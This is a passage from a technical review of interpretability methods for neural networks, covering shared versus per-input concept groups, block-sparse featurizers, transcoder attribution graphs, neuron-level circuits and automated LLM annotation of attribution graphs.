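Small groups steered best in every layer, but the scores varied widely from group to group, with a standard deviation of 0.32 at 1% in layer 23. For recognising concepts, however, keeping 10% gave slightly better results in four of six layers.

The comparison gives semi-NMF some advantages, because two hundred sentences are very few for training a sparse autoencoder, and the researchers describe training the small ones as unstable. The methods also found different concepts, so the test was somewhat different for each. Still, it is notable that semi-NMF beat the large public autoencoders with so little data. The benchmarks used fewer than 500 groups, so it is unclear whether this result holds for thousands.

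### Neurons that related concepts reuse

Shared groups can also be compared by the neurons they contain. Shafran and colleagues examined seven groups in a GPT-2 model, one for each day of the week, and counted how many of their strongest neurons each pair had in common. All seven shared a core of neurons and had little overlap with unrelated groups. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays.

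The researchers then amplified parts of the groups in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the core raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying only the neurons unique to one day raised that day's score, by 0.5 for Tuesday and up to 4.5 for Thursday, and lowered most of the others. Some neighbouring days were exceptions. For example, amplifying the neurons unique to Saturday also raised Sunday's score by 0.7.

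The core neurons and Monday's own neurons are active together on a sentence about Monday, so a method that uses only that sentence would put them all in one group. A method can separate them only if the data also include other days.

To find broader groups, the researchers factorised the recipes again with fewer groups. In GPT-2 Small, groups for single days merged into groups for the middle or end of the week, and then into one for days in general. The researchers checked a larger set of such hierarchies in two newer models by listing the tokens that each narrow group made more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the matching broad group also promoted 46% of those tokens, compared with 5% for a randomly paired group. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 37% and 0%. So the hierarchies partly reflect how the models compute, though more than half of the tokens the narrow groups promoted were not among the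 broad group's top tokens.

### Blocks with several dimensions

The shared dog group at the start of this section fitted neither dog because a single recipe has fixed proportions. A group with two directions, one for ears and one for fur, would fit both dogs exactly and still count as one group. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train groups of this kind on large numbers of inputs in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. They call the groups blocks and the models that learn them block-sparse featurizers.

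The activations x at one position are approximated by a few active blocks:

x ≈ Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks g

D_g contains the block's b directions, and z_g contains b numbers that give the amount of each. In the simplest version, a linear function of x computes initial amounts for every block. The model then keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖ and sets the rest to zero. Within an active block, the amounts can take any value, including negative ones. The length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the proportions between the amounts show which variety of it is present.

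Another version requires the directions within a block to be perpendicular. A third shortens every list by a fixed amount to remove the weakest blocks, instead of keeping a fixed number of blocks.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues first built artificial activations by adding points from known shapes such as circles and spheres. All three versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape's contribution. An ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%, because it split each shape among several features. The artificial data satisfy the method's assumption, so this test shows that blocks work when that assumption holds.

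For the vision model DINOv3, where the true structure is unknown, the researchers compared how many bits each method needs to describe the activations to a given accuracy. The total counts bits for naming the active blocks, the amounts in them, the residual and a share of the storage for the directions. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits. If each block has three directions, an autoencoder that used the same number of directions individually would have to name 30 out of 3,000, which takes about 239 bits. Larger blocks leave a smaller residual but need more numbers. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and these were shorter than those from single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested.

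Blocks had room for 16 directions but effectively used about three on average. In the companion article *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest that this is because images show a three-dimensional world. They also expect that block sparsity will not suit every kind of model.

GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), a familiar test case, has a family of neurons that each respond to curves at particular angles. Sparse autoencoders also divide the angles among many features, but one block covered all the angles. A reader would therefore see one "curve" group, where the position within the group gives the angle, instead of a different feature for each photograph.

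Using a shared dictionary with only a few blocks active at each position reduces the conflict between comparing inputs and fitting each one closely. It does not remove the conflict, because the blocks still have to be learned beforehand. The paper compares the blocks with other shared methods, not with groups made for one image.

### A rule for choosing

Groups made for one input are better for questions about that input alone, such as why a network classified a particular photograph as a Labrador. Questions that compare inputs need shared groups. Shared groups are also needed for short prompts and for photographs in which everything overlaps, because these inputs contain too little variation to separate their contents.

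Before relying on shared groups for a particular input, the researcher should fit them to that input with their recipes fixed, then compare the residual with the one left by groups made for that input alone. The number of groups made for the input should equal the number of shared groups active on it. If the two residuals are similar in size, the shared groups are preferable because their labels carry over between inputs. If the shared groups leave a much larger residual, or one with a large attribution, the input contains something they don't capture and needs its own groups.

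How large a residual is acceptable depends on the task. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues made DINOv3's activations progressively coarser and tested them on three tasks. Classifying images and outlining objects hardly suffered while the activations kept 80% of their variation, but estimating depth needed about 90% to retain 95% of its accuracy. These limits apply to evenly spread rounding errors. A missing group could do more damage with a smaller residual, so doubtful cases should be decided by the residual's attribution.

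## Finding the units that matter for one prompt

For a photograph, a researcher can factorise one layer of GoogLeNet and start interpreting the groups. For a prompt, the researcher first has to find the units that affected the answer.

### Why selection comes before grouping

An 18-layer language model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The prompt is short, so its table of activations has only a few rows, one per token. Neighbouring rows also have less in common than they would for an image. Two adjacent squares of a photograph may show the same patch of fur, whereas "Digital" and "Analytics" supply different letters of the answer.

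The computation also runs through many layers. The model has to recognise the word "Digital" and then, in a later layer and at a different token, raise the score of a token that begins with D. Groups from a single layer would show only part of this process.

Most active neurons have little to do with the answer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or about 459,000 neurons at every token, and its smooth activation function leaves almost none at exactly zero. A factorisation would fit whichever neurons were most active, whether or not they helped produce the answer.

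Discarding weak activations leaves fewer neurons to examine, but still too many. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. At each layer and token, they kept the 320 strongest of the chosen experts' 4,096 neuron activations and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

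inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Attribution to one output can be a much stricter filter, because it keeps only what mattered for that output.

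### Replacing neurons with transcoder features

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) select units by building an attribution graph. The graph shows which units influenced one output on one prompt, and its weighted edges show their effects on each other. The researchers first replace the MLP neurons with learned features, because they consider single neurons too likely to mix unrelated concepts.

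The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder covers a single MLP layer, but each feature of this kind takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can then do the work of several near-copies in successive layers, which makes the graph much simpler. The transcoder computes

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,ℓ′→ℓ a_ℓ′, summed over all layers ℓ′ up to and including ℓ

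Here x_ℓ is the model's running total of activations at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's approximation of the MLP output y_ℓ. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty for each feature is tanh(c × decoder length × activation), where c is a constant the researcher chooses. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is hardly larger for a very active feature than for a fairly active one, so it mostly limits how many features are active.

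Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token.

These features only approximate the MLPs. When the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy ones. Still, a replacement whose answers differ this often needs a correction to explain the original model's answers.

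### Making the effects linear

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for a particular prompt. It adds back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP output, so its activations and outputs match the original model's exactly. It also fixes two other parts of the computation at their values on that prompt.

One fixed part is the attention pattern. Attention moves information between tokens, and the pattern is the set of weights that determine how much each token receives from the tokens before it. Those weights depend on the activations, so a stronger feature could change both what information moves and how much. When the pattern is frozen, only the information can change, in proportion to the feature. The other fixed part is the normalisation denominator, a number the model divides its activations by to control their size.

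After this, one feature's direct effect on another is the first feature's activation times a constant weight. Freezing also determines how to divide the credit in the earlier example, where a score was the product of two activations, 2 and 3. If the 2 is a frozen attention weight and the 3 is a feature, the feature receives the whole 6.

The answer is definite only because the method treats the attention weight as given. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. In the graph for "DAG", the word "National" had minimal influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influenced the attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

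### Computing the edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors of the transcoder, and the possible outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w is the weight between the two in the local replacement model. To find w, the researchers follow every linear route from s to t, through the running total and the frozen attention, and add up the effects. In practice, one backward pass from the target gives the weights from all its sources. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, so the graph accounts for each feature's activation completely.

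In the graph for "DAG", features for a word such as "Digital" lead to features that promote its first letter, which lead to features that promote "DAG". The following numbers are invented to illustrate one such route.

| From | To | Edge | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "Digital" | Feature "digital" | 3 | 75% |
| Error node 1 | Feature "digital" | 1 | 25% |
| Feature "digital" | Feature "say D" | 5 | 100% |
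| Feature "say D" | Output "DAG" | 8 | 80% |
| Error node 2 | Output "DAG" | 2 | 20% |

The first two edges give the "digital" feature an activation of 4. Its weight to "say D" is 1.25, so the edge between them is 4 × 1.25 = 5. The weight from "say D" to the output is 1.6, so that edge is 5 × 1.6 = 8. The output's score is 10.

### Error nodes and the two scores

An error node holds the part of one MLP output, at one token, that the transcoder did not reproduce. It corresponds to the residual in a factorisation, except that the graph includes its effects. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A reader can see that error node 2 added 2 to the score, but not where that contribution came from or what it represents.

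Two scores measure how much the explanation depends on such nodes. Both use the shares in the last column of the table, which come from the edges' absolute values when edges can be negative. A node's influence is the product of the shares along each route to the output, summed over all routes. "Say D" has an influence of 0.8, and so does "digital", because it supplies all the input to "say D". The token "Digital" has an influence of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and each error node has 0.2.

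The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that travels from the prompt's tokens through features, instead of starting at an error node. Here it is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 60%.

The completeness score is the average fraction of a node's direct input that comes from tokens or features, with more influential nodes given more weight. For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature, "say D" gets 100%, and "digital" gets 75% from a token. If their weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, the score is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 2.6, or about 85%.

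The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score because it excludes a whole route if there is an error early in it, while the completeness score still counts the later steps. A graph with high completeness and low replacement may explain the last steps before the answer well without tracing them back to the prompt.

Neither score measures whether the model works as the graph indicates. The local replacement model matches the original's output by construction, but it could produce that output through a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues test the graph by changing features and comparing the results with its predictions. They report general agreement, with some deviations.

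### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. Indirect influence matters because a useful node may have no edge to the output. In the example, "digital" has no such edge, but "say D" would have no input without it.

With the default settings, pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. That is a good tradeoff for a reader, but a pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so it needs grouping too. People usually merge similar nodes into labelled supernodes, which the next section covers.

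### Keeping the model's own neurons

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes considerable computing power and effort. Ameisen and colleagues note that the same procedure can still give useful results on ordinary MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are often the better choice. Neurons need no extra training, and they leave no error nodes because they are the model's actual parts.

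Critics usually object that neuron-based explanations require far too many units. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this excess to two choices in earlier work. One was that studies often treated the entries of an MLP's output as its neurons, although each entry mixes all the neurons in the layer. Arora and colleagues instead use the activations inside the MLP, before the layer mixes them. The nonlinear function acts on each activation individually, which they suspect encourages the model to keep meaningful quantities separate.

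The other choice was integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep networks and needs several backward passes. They replace it with a method called RelP. For a neuron with activation v on a prompt x, its attribution is

RelP(v) = v(x) × ∂m/∂v

This looks like activation times gradient, but RelP computes the gradient of the score m after making the network linear around the prompt. It freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, as in *Circuit Tracing*, and adds two rules for the MLPs.

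The MLPs in Llama use the function SiLU(x) = x × σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. RelP freezes σ(x) when computing the gradient. At x = 2, SiLU outputs 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, so activation times gradient gives 2.18, which is more than the output. With σ frozen at 0.88, the product is 1.76, which matches the output.

The other rule halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two varying quantities. In the example with activations 2 and 3, the gradient for the first is 3, which is halved to 1.5, so its attribution is 1.5 × 2 = 3. The second activation also gets 3, for a total of 6. Integrated gradients gives the same division here, but Arora and colleagues ran it with ten backward passes, while RelP takes one. They prove that RelP conserves the total attribution from layer to layer, though dividing it equally is still a convention for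 sharing credit.

### Subject-verb agreement with about a hundred neurons

Arora and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with unfinished sentences whose next word is a verb. The verb should be "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The score m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

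Because the sentences come in pairs, the researchers could replace v(x) in the formula with the change in activation between the two sentences. Suppose a neuron that detects plurals outputs 3 for "parents" and 1 for "parent", and its gradient is 0.5. Its attribution is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron for family members that outputs 4 in both sentences gets an attribution of zero, however active it is. This method filters neurons better than activity does, but it requires a suitable second sentence. Without one, a researcher would use the original formula, which measures activation from zero. Arora and colleagues report that their findings also hold in that setting.

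They averaged the attributions over 300 training pairs for each sentence type and kept every neuron above a threshold. The same neuron at two tokens counted as two units. There is no natural place for the threshold, so they varied it and tested each resulting set of neurons, called a circuit, on 40 new pairs. The tests ran on the original network, not the linear version. They used two measures:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

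completeness = (m without the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every candidate unit is set to its average activation. Completeness here differs from the completeness score of an attribution graph, and lower values are better. Suppose the full model scores 5 and the model with nothing scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.6 and everything except the circuit scores 1.4, faithfulness is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

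With integrated gradients, circuits made from activations inside the MLP were about 100 times smaller than those made from MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than those made from sparse autoencoder features. With RelP, that difference disappeared. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The autoencoders came from Llama Scope, as in the semi-NMF experiments, and their error terms could be included in the circuit. Results on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

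This is strong evidence that a circuit of neurons can be as small as a circuit of learned features. But the task is simple, with fixed sentence patterns and a choice between two verb forms. The attention layers also kept running, so the hundred neurons are not the whole mechanism. Because the attributions were averages over many sentences, the circuit for one sentence could be smaller or contain different neurons.

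For a single prompt, a researcher can still use the same test and lower the threshold until the selected neurons reproduce most of the score on their own. Arora and colleagues also compute edges between neurons, so the result can be a full attribution graph. ADAG, covered in a later section, groups units by their measured behaviour.

### Whether single neurons have meanings

A small circuit is useful only if people can understand its parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata also helped write *Zoom In*, one of the papers that persuaded the field that most were not.

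A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that responds to one thing with positive values and another with negative values counts as two poles. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related responses during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, although the last phrase does not contain "iy" and looks unrelated to it. Cammarata now describes the GoogLeNet neuron for cat faces and car fronts, mentioned near the start, as a detector of V-shaped outlines. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the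 Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect. The cat legs in the original description are harder to explain this way.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks several of the examples still look polysemantic, and that he doesn't think the work significantly changes the big picture of interpretability.

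Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on the definition. It varies with what counts as one thing and with how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives Cammarata's new estimate as about 70%, from a sample of 500. Because the model is the same, the whole difference comes from better tools and different criteria, but nobody has separated their effects.

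If Cammarata is right, researchers could label each neuron once and reuse the labels to group neurons on any prompt. The labels would be least reliable for weakly active neurons, where related but different meanings appear. If Nanda is right, a neuron's label may omit the meaning that matters on a particular prompt, and a group name based on such labels would omit it too.

Tigges and colleagues avoid part of the argument over definitions by looking at what a neuron does. They trace which earlier units drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then cluster these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others, though some were polysemantic. The method resembles PURE, which separated the meanings of image neurons by what activated them.

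They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, which recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. These results suggest labelling a neuron by the mode that is active on the prompt being studied.

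*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it, which is more relevant to grouping neurons. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John". Someone who read only the inputs would see a mixture of computer security and the Bible, even though the neuron's contribution is the same each time. The paper explains that a neuron always adds the same fixed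 vector, scaled by its activation, so its contributions differ mainly in when they occur and how strong they are.

This finding supports hard partitions on a single prompt. The earlier example split a fur channel between the puppy and the kitten because both animals activated it at once. If a language-model neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time, assigning it to just one group should usually lose little information. That group may still differ between prompts, so the "John" neuron could belong to a group about password cracking on one prompt and a group about the Gospels on another.

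The result is also compatible with a much less optimistic view of neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes them as polysemantic, because each contributes to several features depending on the context. This is a serious obstacle to interpreting a network's weights without reference to any input, but it matters less when grouping neurons on one prompt, where the context is fixed.

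Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so it is reasonable to compare neurons from different layers by their outputs and group them together. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. So even if every neuron had a clear label, a reader would still need groups to see how the model recalled that fact.

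Nanda is also concerned about combinations of neurons. Hindustan Times reports the example of a neuron for pointed objects that might contribute to a dangerous plan when a neuron for socks is also active. Neither label would reveal this, so a researcher would have to measure the neurons' combined effect.

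## Grouping by written descriptions, by people and by language models

A researcher can form supernodes from a pruned attribution graph by describing in words what each node represents and merging the nodes that have the same function on the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic did this by hand in 2025, and a language model can now do a version of it for a few cents.

### The Dallas prompt

A standard test case is the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Fact:" in front, and the model answered "Austin". The model might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a group of Texas features that affects the answer would be evidence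 for the two-step route.

For each feature in the graph, the researchers read the passages of text where it was most active and the list of output tokens it most strongly promoted. They then formed groups such as these:

| Group | What its members respond to or promote |
|---|---|
| Capital | Four features respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Others respond to the idea more generally, including in Chinese, Turkish and Hindi. |
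| Texas | The features respond to various subjects connected with the state, but not to one particular city. |
| Say a capital | One feature promotes the names of US state capitals and another favours national capitals. A third promotes seemingly unrelated tokens, but is often active just before the name of a national capital. |
| Say Austin | One feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, but the token it promotes most is "Austin". |

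The word "say" marks groups of output features, which matter mainly for the tokens they promote. Someone who read only the passages would have mistaken the landmark feature for a Texas feature. For the third feature in "say a capital", only the passages were informative, not the output tokens. Output tokens are least useful for features in early layers, which affect the answer mostly through other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also consider a feature's role in the graph before calling it an output feature.

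The edges between the groups show two routes to the answer. In the two-step route, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, with some help from features for "state", while the capital group activates "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" then raise the score of "Austin", directly and through "say Austin". In the shortcut, an edge runs directly from Dallas to "say Austin".

### Testing the groups by intervention

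The graph describes a replacement model, so the researchers tested the groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They fixed the groups and their labels before measuring anything. They then suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations, a stronger change than setting them to zero.

Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When "say a capital" was suppressed, the model completed the sentence with words that did not name a capital.

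Suppression can lower the score of "Austin" just by disrupting the model, so the researchers also tried to produce a different, specific answer. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a California group where the Texas group had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Some similar swaps needed stronger activation, and in those cases the new features did not represent a US state.

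The swap is convincing evidence that the Texas group carries the intermediate step, because disrupting the model in general would not produce the right capital for another state. But the swap tests the group as a whole, so the answer would probably still have changed to "Sacramento" if a few of the Texas features had been irrelevant.

The measured effects on other groups are weaker evidence than the effects on the model's output. The method holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer necessarily agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the output the most important check.

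*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between five organisations, reports that Gemma-2-2B also takes both routes, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Gemma-2-2B is a relatively weak open model from Google. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and it also used shortcuts from Dallas to Austin.

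### What people judge by

Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar incoming and outgoing edges. They choose among these criteria based on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. In general, they want members of a group to promote each other and push later nodes in the same direction.

It is easy to describe a feature without noticing whether it promotes or suppresses an output. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a late-layer feature that is active when "Austin" is the likely next token but makes that answer less likely. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Someone who read only the passages that activate this feature might label it "say Austin" and group it with features that have the opposite effect.

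Whether two features belong together also depends on the prompt. In the "DAG" example from the previous section, three features respond to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merge them because only the initial D matters for the acronym and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. If the task were to copy the word with its original capitalization, case could matter and the features might belong in separate groups.

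A group's label describes what its members have in common on one prompt, and may leave out much of what each member responds to elsewhere. For example, one of the Texas features on the Dallas prompt responds to text about law and government in Texas. Law has little to do with the state's capital, so the feature can be grouped with the others under the label "Texas". On a question about Texas courts, a researcher would probably separate it from features for Texas geography.

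A group can even include polysemantic features. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen's team included a feature in the Michael Jordan group that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. Only its response to the name is relevant on this prompt.

Such judgements are hard to reduce to a formula. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their output vectors and by their edges in the graph, but neither method produced every kind of group they needed. They did not measure how coherent their handmade groups were, and left readers to judge that. Lindsey and colleagues call their simplified diagrams subjective and acknowledge that the diagrams lose information.

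The work is also slow. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes, but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and testing it can take longer. At one to two hours each, a thousand graphs would take one person roughly six months to a year of full-time work. Lindsey and colleagues also report that they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

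### Giving the descriptions to a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for the simplest useful way to automate the grouping. They studied Gemma-2-2B, using transcoders that each cover a single layer, and used another language model, GPT-5 mini, for all the describing and sorting. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Describe each feature.** GPT-5 mini receives five passages that activated the feature, the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses, and the original prompt. It writes a label of up to five words and a short elaboration. On the Dallas prompt, the labels included "Texas (state)", "say capital city" and "capital (economics)".
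2. **Propose groups.** GPT-5 mini receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, the prompt, and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. It names a set of groups, sorts the features into them, and leaves out those that seem irrelevant.
3. **Assign the rest.** The remaining features follow in batches of 50. Each one joins an existing group or stays ungrouped. GPT-5 mini can also create a new group, but its instructions say that this should be rare.
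4. **Refine.** In a final pass, GPT-5 mini merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones, improves unclear names and moves misplaced features.

The instructions include rules based on some of the habits of human researchers. A feature that represents Texas must not share a group with one that promotes saying "Texas", and features that suppress a concept must have their own group. Features for grammar or punctuation normally stay ungrouped. How finely to divide the rest depends on the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, for example, features for several neighbouring southern states might form one group, while those for Texas form another.

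The rules also cover words with more than one meaning. For example, the feature labelled "capital (economics)" responds to "capital" in passages about loans and investment, a sense that is irrelevant to the Dallas prompt. If GPT-5 mini has made groups for such senses, the last step should merge them into a fallback group named "capital (general)", separate from the group for capital cities.

The cost depends mainly on the number of features. It was about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features, and about 60 cents for one with around 585. A thousand small graphs would cost roughly $50. The comparison with one to two hours of a researcher's time is not quite fair, because the researcher also understands the graph by the end.

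### Comparison with groups made by people

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with handmade ones on 15 graphs that came with circuit-tracer, a public tool for building attribution graphs. The prompts included acronyms, simple sums, grammar, and facts in several languages. For every group, whoever had made it, a language model wrote one description based on the descriptions of its members. A language model then took two tests with that group description:

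- In feature detection, it saw ten feature descriptions and had to pick the only one that came from the group. Guessing would score 10%.
- In text detection, it saw ten passages and had to pick the five that activated members of the group. Guessing would score 50%.

The wrong options came from ungrouped features in the same graph.

| Groups made by | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped | Features per group |
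|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 | 4.9 |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 | 4.0 |
| Pipeline, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 | 7.1 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 | 26.4 |
| Random choice | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The pipeline's advantage in feature detection is less impressive than it looks, because the test scores groups by whether their features' descriptions match, which is how the pipeline forms them. People also considered the features' roles in the graph. A person who put the landmark feature in "say Austin" because of the token it promotes would lose points if the feature's description mentioned only landmarks.

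The choice of wrong options probably helped the pipeline too. The people grouped about 34 of some 585 features per graph, so many of the features they left out may have fit one of their groups. When the pipeline processed every feature, it had already grouped most of the suitable ones, so the rest were easier to rule out. This would explain why its score was about 81% to 83% when it processed the top 50, 100, 150 or 200 features, but 93.4% when it processed them all.

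Text detection is a fairer comparison because it uses the passages themselves, although the descriptions came from similar passages. The people and the pipeline scored almost equally on it. The overall results were similar with other language models as judges. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the people scored 72.0% in text detection and the full pipeline scored 70.9%, while the pipeline kept its large lead in feature detection. The results support the claim that the automatic groups are about as easy to recognise from their descriptions as handmade ones, but they do not show that the groups explain the model's answer equally well.

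The refining step mostly reduced the number of groups. Without it, the full pipeline produced an average of 11.1 groups per graph instead of 8.3, and scores were only about one percentage point lower.

### Recovering the intermediate step

A more demanding test is whether the pipeline finds a step that researchers already expect. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features but the pipeline did not group them, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

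These groups have sensible names and also affect Gemma-2-2B's answers. In steering experiments, setting a group's activations to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling them raised it, both on prompts the model had answered correctly and on those it had got wrong.

A useful control would be to change equally influential features that do not share a label. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which groups features by their responses to test prompts, includes such a baseline.

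The pipeline may score lower than 97% on unfamiliar tasks. The instructions mention neighbouring states and countries as concepts worth keeping, and give "say California" as a good group name, which suits questions about capitals. The researchers also knew which group to look for, whereas on a new prompt someone would have to recognise an important group without knowing the expected step.

The pipeline worked less well on ordinary neurons. Patel and colleagues repeated the test on graphs of MLP neurons, built with code from *ADAG* (2026), which groups units by their attributions. They wrote separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. The pipeline grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", it found a Vermont group among the transcoder features but not among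 the neurons.

Patel's team suggest that many neurons do not represent a clean concept, which seems to conflict with Cammarata's view that most neurons are understandable. But the low percentage does not show which view is right, because the pipeline also leaves out neurons with a clear meaning if they concern grammar or seem irrelevant to the prompt, and the models differ.

### Searching a thousand graphs

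When grouping takes little effort, researchers can look for interesting mechanisms without choosing a prompt in advance. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. They kept only places where Gemma's most likely next word was the actual next word and had a probability of at most 80%, and they excluded words such as "the". After the pipeline had grouped each graph, GPT-5.4 rated it from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including hidden intermediate concepts, competing answers and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers used these ratings to choose ten graphs to review, and found two of them interesting.

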